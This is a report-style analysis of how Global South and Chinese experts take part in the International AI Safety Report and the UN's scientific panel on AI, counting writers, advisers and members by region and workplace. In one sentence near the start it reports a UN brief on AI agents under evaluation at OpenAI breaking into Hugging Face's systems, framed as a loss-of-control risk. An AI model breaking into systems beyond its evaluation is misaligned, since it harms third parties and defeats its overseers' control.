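# Participation of the Global South and China in International AI Science Assessment

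## What an international AI assessment is and how people take part in one

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which experts evaluate existing research for governments. They compare published studies and report where specialists agree, where they disagree, and what is still unknown. They do not tell governments what to do. Climate scientists have worked this way since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and two international bodies now do something similar for AI.

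The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) came first, and originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's web page on how the project works, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, an interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. The Safety Report is about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, such as writing text and code or producing images. The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's new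 panel. More than 30 people write the Safety Report, and over 100 experts contribute in some way.

That new panel is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly set out its mandate in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly asked for one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with thematic briefs where the members think them necessary, and it excluded military uses. It appointed the members in February 2026 for three years. They first met in March and had published a preliminary report by 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Their first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), followed in September. It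 summarises the UN Panel's findings on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the UN Panel has promised the next annual report in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

### The roles, and what each can change

People can influence an assessment from eight positions, and the two bodies fill them differently.

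| Role | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Governments at the Bletchley summit, with the UK as host | UN General Assembly |
| Nominating | Governments and international organisations, for the Expert Advisory Panel | Open call and government nominations; the Secretary-General proposes a list, the Assembly appoints |
| Chairing | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio (Canada) and Maria Ressa (Philippines) |
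| Drafting | The writing team | The 40 members, with three support staff from the UN University |
| Advising | Expert Advisory Panel and senior advisers | Outside experts, informally; governments, through a dialogue in the Assembly |
| Reviewing | Subject specialists, companies, civil society groups | The members |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
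| Producing the research | Authors of the studies that the writers cite | Authors of the studies that the members cite |

The bodies that commission an assessment set its subject but have little control over the text after that. Because the Assembly excluded the military domain, the UN Panel left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The Assembly can decline to renew the Panel when it reviews the arrangement at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, but it cannot amend the Panel's reports. To win political support, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have let an advisory council revise the annual report's language by a two-thirds majority and approve the final version, but Resolution 79/325 contains no such step.

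Nominating matters much more at the UN than for the Safety Report, because a government whose candidate reaches the UN Panel has helped choose an author, while one that nominates someone to the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel has chosen a commentator. Governments keep no formal control in either case. UN Panel members promise not to accept instructions from any government, and the Safety Report's nominees give only technical feedback. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page that lists these nominees, they are also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries after publication.

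On paper, the chair of the Safety Report is the most powerful individual in either process. The UK government's statement of principles and procedures, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gives the chair the final decision on scope, writers, and content, down to the wording. Those rules covered the first report. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership, while the chair kept ultimate responsibility. The UN Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The UN General Assembly tasked the co-chairs with reporting to it up to twice a year, but did not give them the power to overrule the other 38 members.

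Writers make most of the choices that a reader will notice, such as which studies to include, how much room to give a topic and how firmly to state a finding. For the Safety Report, they also decide what to do with everyone else's comments, which they take up "where appropriate". UN Panel members required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, Ressa told reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members don't have to endorse every point, but presumably they can't include one that most of their colleagues doubt. So a UN Panel member from a small country can raise a subject that nobody else would have raised, but the panel may still leave it out if the available evidence persuades too few members.

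The 2024 rules required the chair and the secretariat to seek consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel. If that failed, the chair decided, and dissenting advisers could ask to have their objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules gave reviewers no such right, so their influence depends on persuading the writers. In the Safety Report's first round of review, subject specialists read early drafts; in the second, companies, civil society groups and both sets of advisers read a consolidated draft. The UN Panel worked faster, producing its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its members present the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts.

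The secretariat's role is harder to judge from outside. The UK government's 2024 rules call it administrative, but its duties include collating the advisers' comments, coordinating the edits that follow, and advising the chair on the choice of writers. These duties don't let the secretariat decide the wording, but they put its staff between the people who comment and the people who write. For the Safety Report, some of those staff work for one government, the UK's, which agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

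The same worry shaped the design of the UN Panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* recounts that governments wanted to limit the UN's own role to administrative and logistical support. They were unwilling to place the secretariat in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office still coordinates it. The three drafting assistants answer to the UN Panel on substance and to the UN University only for administration, which is meant to protect the members' independence. Funding is a separate weakness, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the UN Panel from existing resources and invited voluntary donations, including for the travel of participants from developing countries. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed, and the secretariat acknowledges that the UN Panel could not have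 done its work without them.

Researchers influence an assessment even if they hold no position in it, because its findings are limited to what research has covered. The UN Panel's members describe the evidence on AI's impacts as concentrated in high-income, English-language settings, and economic studies as biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. Their own report illustrates this. To argue that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, the members compare two rich countries: the United States, where employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and Denmark, where researchers found effects near zero. A member who wants to know how AI affects informal traders in Lagos or Dhaka can have the report note that evidence is missing, but has no study to cite.

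### The Global South, and why China stands apart

"Global South" here means developing countries, roughly the members of the Group of 77, the coalition through which they negotiate at the UN. The label covers very different countries, and for AI it fits China worst. China is diplomatically close to the group, which issues joint statements as "the Group of 77 and China", but it is second only to the United States as a producer of AI.

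Compute is the processing power that developers and researchers need to train, run or test AI models, and most of it sits in large clusters of specialised chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few organisations can afford the compute to train one. According to figures the UN Panel collected for 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and all other countries together 10%. The same figures show that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13.

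China had 50% more compute than all other countries outside the United States combined, and nearly three times as many notable models. It is therefore counted separately from the Global South. If Chinese scientists were included, an assessment body could recruit two people from Beijing and report progress for developing countries, even though a researcher in Burkina Faso would have no better access to frontier models than before.

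The figures omit clusters that their owners haven't disclosed, and which models count as "notable" depends on the judgement of the people who compile the list. A bigger problem for this report is that "the rest of the world" groups Germany, Japan and South Korea with Senegal and Pakistan. The Global South's share of the 10% and of the 13 models is therefore unknown, though probably small.

Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Assessors from countries that don't produce these models will often have to judge them from other people's descriptions, as will many academics in the countries that do.

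### Credible, salient, legitimate

Whether this matters depends on what one wants from an assessment. The terms usually used to judge one come from research on environmental science and policy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) asked why decision makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest, and proposed three tests: salience, credibility and legitimacy. The argument later appeared in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

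- Credibility: does the user think the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate? Few users can check this for themselves, so they go by signs such as which experts took part.
- Salience: does the information bear on a choice that the user actually faces? Farmers need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall.
- Legitimacy: does the user see the process as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for the values and circumstances of the people it concerns?

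All three are judgements by a particular audience, so readers in London can accept a report that readers in Nairobi reject. A report can also pass one test and fail another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s focused on questions that interested its scientists. Its main audience was the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in those questions and largely ignored the report, and better science would not have changed that.

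Cash and colleagues argue that information must meet a minimum on each test, and that a surplus on one does not make up for failing another. They argue that adding developing-country scientists to an assessment dominated by northern scientists can bring in missing knowledge, prompt more relevant questions and give more people a sense of ownership, which would improve the information on all three tests. But wider inclusion can also reframe an issue so that it is no longer relevant to some users, and lead readers to suspect that politics has influenced the science. They had found no formula for balancing these effects. Their evidence was substantial for its kind: *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on crisis warnings, credits the 2003 article with more than 30 case studies. The 2002 cases came from groundwater, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries, where users often learn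 within a season or two whether the experts were right. Governments that read about loss of control over AI may wait much longer to find out, and in the meantime they have more reason to judge an assessment by who took part and how.

Participation in the Safety Report and the UN Panel raises three questions. The first is who holds which role. Nationality is only part of the answer, because experts often work in a different country from the one they are listed under, and because a place among the writers matters more than a place among the advisers. The second is what changed in the content. The Safety Report narrowed its scope on purpose, and the Assembly wrote "opportunities" into the UN Panel's mandate before the panel had any members, so a topic that appears in one report and not in the other may have nothing to do with who the members were. The third is which governments and researchers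 trusted the findings as sound, useful and fairly made, and which did not.

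## The International AI Safety Report: who writes and who advises

Thirty-three people worked under the chair to write the February 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Only one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, has a listed employer outside Europe, the United States and Canada. Ng's listed employer is Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

Bengio and colleagues list an employer for nearly every writer and adviser but give no nationalities, so the table counts each writer, senior adviser and staff member once, in the country where their employer has its head office. It counts nominees to the Expert Advisory Panel under the country that nominated them. The Global South column covers members of the Group of 77, and China has its own column.

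| Role in the 2026 edition | Total | Europe, US and Canada | China | Global South | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 2 independent |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 7 countries, 3 international organisations |
| Secretariat staff | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report has two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a wider group of 24. Eleven of the writers have American employers, and about as many have British ones. Ng is in the wider group, so no chapter lead has a post in China or the Global South. The two senior advisers in the Global South column are Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

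The Expert Advisory Panel has a very different makeup, with 11 of the 29 nominating countries in the Group of 77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico and Türkiye are outside the group and so are counted as "other"; a looser definition of the Global South would include them and raise the total to 13. The EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hold the other three seats.

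Countries don't always nominate scientists. When the UK government listed the members in July 2025, officials and government advisers held five of the eleven Global South seats, university academics held three, the heads of other institutes held two, and the Philippine seat was vacant. Richer countries send officials too, and the American nominee at the time was a government lawyer.

Counting writers by workplace understates their experience of developing countries. A Kenyan economist at a think tank in Washington, for example, counts as American, although she may know a great deal about Kenya. The count is a better guide to which institutions pay for the writers' time. Reclassifying two or three people would not change the pattern.

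### From first draft to final text

Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led work on the first edition, advised Bengio during those months. The writers then drafted their sections. Outside specialists reviewed these first, and everyone else then reviewed a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues thank about 70 informal reviewers by name, probably including the specialists, but don't list the reviewers' employers.

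The writing team and the chair decided what to do with the comments. Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the panel meets at least twice for each report and sees a near-final version, so its members have more than one chance to object.

When advisers are consulted matters almost as much as whether they are consulted. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" before it commented on the full draft. A nominee can ask for a new topic while the scope is being set. Someone who first reads a consolidated draft can correct a claim or suggest an example, but is presumably too late to get a new chapter added.

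Official descriptions of the panel's role have narrowed. In 2024 the UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the interim edition. From October 2025 the official wording was that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The panel's powers may not have changed, since the rules had always made it advisory. The newer wording does protect governments, because it appears alongside a statement that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy.

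The influence of the advisers' comments is hard to judge from outside, because none of the three editions includes the comments or the writers' replies. A reader can't check, for example, whether a comment from Nigeria or Indonesia changed a paragraph. The interim edition had a separate section for differing views, but the two later editions don't. Perhaps the writers settled every serious disagreement, or perhaps nobody asked to have an objection recorded.

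### The Bletchley guest list

The countries on the panel are there because of a decision about who should attend the two-day AI Safety Summit in 2023. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, limited it to about 100 people because of the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

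Both are sensible reasons for keeping a meeting small, but the organisers then used the same list for the scientific advisers. On the summit's second day, the UK government commissioned the report and planned to draw the panel from the countries attending "and other partner countries". Three months later, the government's rules allowed the UN and the nations present at Bletchley to nominate members.

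The lists of declaration signatories, confirmed summit guests and panel nominees don't fully match. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 28 countries and the EU. New Zealand was a confirmed guest but joined the declaration only in October 2024. Mexico is neither in the declaration nor among the confirmed guests, yet it has had a nominee since the interim edition. Later official notices say the panel comes from the 30 nations the UK invited, so Mexico may have been invited but not attended.

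Only three of Africa's 54 countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, have nominees. South Africa and Egypt, two of the continent's largest economies, have none. India is the only South Asian country with a nominee, which leaves out Pakistan and Bangladesh, and no country in Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands has one. Rwanda is the only country with a nominee that is on the UN's list of least developed countries. About 120 of the Group of 77's more than 130 members have no nominee.

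The 2024 rules called for a review of the membership after each AI summit. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, offered no new candidates because all 20 governments named in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) had been part of the Bletchley group. No new country joined as a result of the Paris summit of February 2025 either. Between the interim edition and the 2026 edition, the OECD joined the panel and the United States was no longer listed as a nominating country. The membership otherwise stayed the same, although several governments changed their nominee.

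The summit's guest list also overlaps with the list of writers' employers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the organisations that had confirmed they would attend, including Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford, Mila, the Alan Turing Institute, Apollo Research and Concordia AI. Thirteen of the 33 writers in 2026 work for an organisation on that list. No rule required this, but the summit and the writing team probably drew on the same fairly small network of people already working on the risks of advanced AI.

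### The missing American nominee

The United States had a nominee in the interim edition, the January 2025 edition and the official list of July 2025, which named Abby Warren of the Commerce Department. Two shorter updates, published in October and November 2025, still counted 30 countries. By February 2026 the number was 29, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), on the chair's website, gives the same figure.

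Bengio confirmed when the report came out that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The reason is not documented, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The US government may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been retreating further from international cooperation, as it did when it left the World Health Organization that same winter.

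The withdrawal was a diplomatic loss, but it had little visible effect on who wrote the report. The eleven writers with American employers stayed, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Kenya had a nominee but no writer, a much weaker position than the American one for influencing the text.

### Three editions compared

In a UK government press release of February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". This is true only if commenting counts as writing, because the 2026 writers' employers are based in about seven countries, and no edition has had a writer whose listed employer was in the Global South.

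| Edition | Writers employed outside Europe, the US and Canada | Senior advisers employed outside them | Nominating countries | African organisations among the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 2 of 17 | 7 of 26 | 30 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 32 | 30 | 2 |
| February 2026 | 1 of 33 | 4 of 24 | 29 | 5 |

These numbers are small enough that one person's change of job can alter them. Pascale Fung is counted under Hong Kong in the interim edition and under Meta, her new employer, in the next. Still, the writing team nearly doubled without adding anyone from a new region. The first two editions had a senior adviser at a Nigerian organisation, Olubayo Adekanmbi, and the third has nobody at an African organisation.

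The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, gives a headline total of 96 contributing experts, which combines different roles. It equals the sum of the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 nominees. About a third of the experts were therefore people whom governments and international organisations had nominated to comment, and this group included most of the experts from the Global South.

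Where participation has widened is among the outside reviewers. The interim edition credited five organisations with comments, all of them based in the UK. By January 2025 there were 33 civil society and industry reviewers, including the Certa Foundation in Rwanda and Lelapa AI, a South African company. The 2026 edition has 48, and those from Africa, Asia and Latin America are:

- **Africa:** the African Centre for Technology Studies and Qhala, a technology company, both in Kenya; the Certa Foundation's Center for Law and Innovation and Digital Umuganda, a language technology company, both in Rwanda; and the Equiano Institute, which works on AI in Africa.
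- **Asia:** Digital Futures Lab and NASSCOM in India; AI Safety Asia; LG AI Research and Naver in South Korea; G42 in the United Arab Emirates; two Israeli institutes, the Israel Democracy Institute and the Meir Shamgar Center; and the Türkiye Artificial Intelligence Policies Association.
- **Latin America:** none that is clearly identifiable. Bengio and colleagues don't give locations for the EON Institute, the HumAIne Foundation or HumAIn, and one or more of these may be Latin American.

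Five African reviewers are an improvement on two, though the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names four from Australia alone. All the African reviewers whose base is known are in countries that also have a nominee. The 2024 rules contain no procedure for choosing reviewers, but panel members may have suggested organisations they knew. If so, the Bletchley list has also shaped this group.

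### Is this a reasonable way to run it?

The best argument for a small and closely connected team is speed. Writing for the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were well ahead of anything in the text. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argued that the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication, and a second update came out the following month.

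Producing updates quickly seems to narrow participation further, though. Eighteen people wrote the first update, and thirteen wrote *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). None of the thirteen had a listed employer outside Europe, the US and Canada, and even Ng was absent. The acknowledgements list a few individual readers and no civil society groups. Governments that wanted the latest findings in late 2025 got them from a narrower group than the one behind the full report.

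The second argument is that the writers need expertise, because they have to judge new and often unreviewed work on how models behave. Some of their employers produce that work. Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and capabilities, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Companies that build frontier models can correct errors as reviewers, but none of the 2026 writers lists such a company as an employer. This seems right to me, because those companies know the most about the models but also have the most to gain from a favourable account of them.

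Bengio made sure the UK agreed that the writers would have complete independence, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the content as free of industry and government influence. The American refusal tested this independence. Bengio published the 2026 edition without the United States, which could have delayed it or bargained over its wording if every government had been required to approve the text.

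The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN's panel have two standing advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. The Safety Report instead collects comments from both groups on a single draft. Standing councils would give smaller organisations more time to make their case, but they would also require more meetings and slow the report down.

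The counts support the criticism that participants from the Global South mostly hold roles without control of the text. Eleven Global South countries can comment through their nominees, and at least eight organisations from those countries can comment as reviewers, but nobody employed in the Global South helps decide what to do with the comments. Good comments often persuade good writers, as the usual reply to this criticism points out, but they can only respond to a draft. By then, the people who choose the studies and examples have settled much of what there is to discuss.

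Speed and independence don't really answer this criticism. A team of 33 could include five people from Nairobi, São Paulo or Bangalore without growing, and they would be as independent of their governments as the Oxford writers are of theirs. The 2024 rules let the chair choose the writers. They required a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise but set no regional minimum, so they neither required nor ruled out the present makeup.

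Expertise is the more serious defence, because few institutions in the Global South have the compute or model access to do frontier research. This defence is strong for the chapters on biological weapons or loss of control, but weaker for labour markets or the finding that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Knowing how a frontier model was trained does little to explain that figure, and an economist in Lagos may well understand it better.

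## The UN Panel: how its forty members were chosen

The General Assembly limited who could hold a seat on the UN Panel before anyone applied. The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. Seventeen are from the Global South and two are from China. The chair of the Safety Report, by contrast, may choose writers from any country, and nearly all of them work in Europe, the United States or Canada.

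Those figures are based on nationality, and the UN Panel is less diverse by workplace. Nine members clearly work in the Global South, while seven work in the United States, whose government voted against the whole list.

### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose all 40 names. He had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, and to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them. The Assembly did not disqualify people who have such interests or require the UN to publish the disclosures. It excluded only UN employees outright.

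The only numerical limit is that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and no region has a quota. Guterres could have met the limit with two people from each of 20 countries, but only China, Germany and the United States have two members. The UN Panel's breadth is therefore due more to his judgement than to the rule. His term ends in December 2026, before the members' terms expire in February 2029, and his successor could propose a much narrower list without breaking the rule.

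A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) limited the number of members only by nationality. By August, diplomats had added the limit on affiliations and the words about developing countries, and had removed a reference to "other nominations" besides those from governments.

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have in choosing the panel's members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The Assembly settled on giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, so governments could propose experts but Guterres did not have to choose them.

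The disagreement shows that representation can mean two things. A government may feel represented by a scientist it has chosen, or a country may be represented by a scientist who knows it well and has no obligation to its government. Negotiators for developing countries wanted more of the first kind than they got. The outcome was closer to the second, with a public call that let scientists apply without their government's help.

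### The open call and the review

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It was open to specialists in AI, including AI safety, to people who apply AI in fields such as health, climate or agriculture, and to people who study its effects, ethics or governance. Applicants filled in a form in English and emailed a résumé of up to three pages. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat.

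The post is unpaid and takes a lot of time. In June 2026 Bengio told the General Assembly that most members had two or three meetings a week while writing their first report, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A professor at a well-funded university can probably fit that around a salaried job. It is harder for a lecturer with a heavy teaching load, or for a consultant who earns nothing for those hours. The UN's figures do not break down applicants by workplace, so it is unclear whether the workload and lack of pay put people off. These conditions may help explain why several members from developing countries work abroad.

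Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO (the UN's organisation for education, science and culture) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres described this review as independent. It may have been independent of governments and companies, but the technology office is part of Guterres's own Secretariat, and staff from all three bodies now support the UN Panel. UN News (2026) reported that Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat with that office, joined Guterres in presenting the list to journalists. Sorting through 2,600 candidates goes well beyond the administrative role that governments had wanted for the UN.

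The UN says that it assessed all the candidates on their expertise, then picked the 40 with disciplines, regions, gender and governments' nominations in mind. Its public account doesn't include how the three bodies scored candidates, how many of the 40 had government backing, or how many candidates passed the expertise assessment. The last number would be the most useful for judging the effect on quality. If 500 people passed, choosing among them for regional balance lost the UN Panel very little expertise, but if only 50 did, the loss could have been considerable.

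### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres announced his list of members on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. Eight days later the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The count does not include the other 72 of the UN's 193 members. Less than six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted the resolution establishing the panel without a vote, but this time the United States requested one.

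AP (2026) reported that Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the UN Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

The charge of overreach is hard to reconcile with the UN Panel's powers, since the panel cannot regulate anyone and its reports may not prescribe policy. But according to the UN summary of the meeting, the American objection also covered the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments gather each year to receive the panel's report and discuss policy. The United States may have been less worried about the assessment than about what other governments would do with it.

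Lovelace had a better case on transparency, because the UN has explained its criteria much more fully than its choices. Her point about authoritarian regimes is harder to assess, since she names no country in the remarks AP quotes. If she meant China and Russia, they have three members between them. The report needs broad consensus, so three members could not insert a finding on their own, though they might help to block one. Ressa told the Assembly in June that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues. As co-chair, she has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot check her claim against the drafts.

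Ukraine had a narrower objection. It supported the UN Panel and joined an EU statement welcoming it, but had serious reservations about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate warned of a conflict of interest, citing his links with Russian institutions, especially a management post at a large state-owned bank. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Official ties are not unusual among the members. Qinghua Lu, for example, works for Australia's national science agency, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The war presumably explains why Ukraine singled out Neznamov. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained.

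The UN's summary contains no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Several of the UN Panel's supporters set their own conditions at the meeting. The British delegate, for example, urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

The American vote did not affect the membership. The two Americans on the list, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, joined the UN panel with the other members. The US government cannot recall them, whereas its withdrawal from the Safety Report removed its nominee from the Expert Advisory Panel.

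### Nationality and workplace

The table groups the members by the country the UN gives for each of them (middle column) and by the place of their main job (last column). The job locations come from the biographies on the UN's *Panel Members* page, as far as these make them clear. AP is the source for the employer of Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members. The UN divides its member states into five regional groups, and "Western Europe and others" also includes Australia, Canada, Israel and Türkiye, as well as the United States for elections.

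| UN regional group | By listed country | By workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 21 |
| Workplace unclear | – | 4 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** |

Seven members account for most of the difference:

- Tegawendé Bissyandé (Burkina Faso), University of Luxembourg
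- Adji Bousso Dieng (Senegal), Princeton University, United States
- Mennatallah El-Assady (Egypt), ETH Zurich, Switzerland
- Hoda Heidari (Iran), Carnegie Mellon University, United States
- Aleksandra Korolova (Latvia), Princeton University, United States
- Rita Orji (Nigeria), Dalhousie University, Canada
- Alvitta Ottley (Saint Kitts and Nevis), Washington University in St. Louis, United States

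The biographies of Carlos Coello Coello (Mexico), Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde), Bilal Mateen (Pakistan) and Maximilian Nickel (Germany) do not make clear where they work. If all four work in their home regions, the last column becomes 4, 9, 3, 2 and 22, so the pattern hardly changes. Every member known to work outside their home region works in Western Europe or North America.

Africa is the region most affected by members working elsewhere. Half of its eight members have their main job in Europe or North America. The three who clearly work in Africa are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende in Uganda. No member clearly has a main job in French-speaking Africa, although Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Four members come from countries on the UN's list of least developed countries (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia,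 Senegal and Uganda), but only Nakatumba Nabende clearly has her main job in one.

The count of nine members with employers in the Global South is somewhat generous. Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian, runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Tuka Alhanai works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. The count of the Safety Report's writers used the location of each employer's head office. By that method, Tadesse and Alhanai would count as American, which would leave seven members in the count.

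The limit of two members per nationality did little to reduce the presence of American institutions. Besides Kumar and Palmer, five members work in the United States: Dieng, Heidari, Korolova, Ottley and Silvio Savarese, an Italian who is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. Ressa works at Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded, and also has a professorship at Columbia University. The limit of two members per affiliation may have mattered more. Princeton has two members, as does ETH Zurich, where El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf are professors, so neither university could have had a third.

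Neither nationality nor workplace fully describes a member's ties to a country. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, counted El-Assady among four members who bring European expertise to the UN Panel, but she may also know Egyptian universities and their problems far better than her colleagues in Zurich do. Scientists who move abroad often keep students, relatives and research partners in their home country. But they apply for grants in their new country, teach its students and use its computers, and after ten years they may know the old one mainly from visits.

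The UN Panel has a much wider base than the Safety Report, even when members are counted by where they work. About half of its members work in Europe, the United States or Canada, compared with 30 of the Safety Report's 33 writers. Of the eight African countries with a member on the UN Panel, only Nigeria has a nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. By nationality, the Western group still has 15 of the UN Panel's 40 seats, although it includes only about 29 of the UN's 193 member states.

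### Did the spread of nationalities cost expertise?

Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned that the limit of two members per nationality or affiliation could exclude world-class talent. The concern is reasonable because the United States produces more notable models than any other country but is held to the same limit. A panel with too few people who have trained or tested a frontier model could simply repeat what developers publish.

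Few members seem to have that experience. Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology company. Going by the biographies, these are Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta, Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft and Savarese at Salesforce. Of the four companies, Google DeepMind and Meta are most clearly frontier developers. Microsoft also builds models, but Abebe Tadesse's laboratory develops applications with governments and charities. Jian Wang, the other Chinese member, founded Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a research laboratory. Two more members, Neznamov at Sberbank and Leslie Teo at AI Singapore, work for organisations that build language models but are outside the leading group. Teo leads AI Singapore's SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia.

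At most three of the 40 members work at a frontier developer, and Wang helped build a company that now produces leading models. The biographies are only a few sentences long and mention few earlier jobs, so this count probably misses some former employees. None mentions OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

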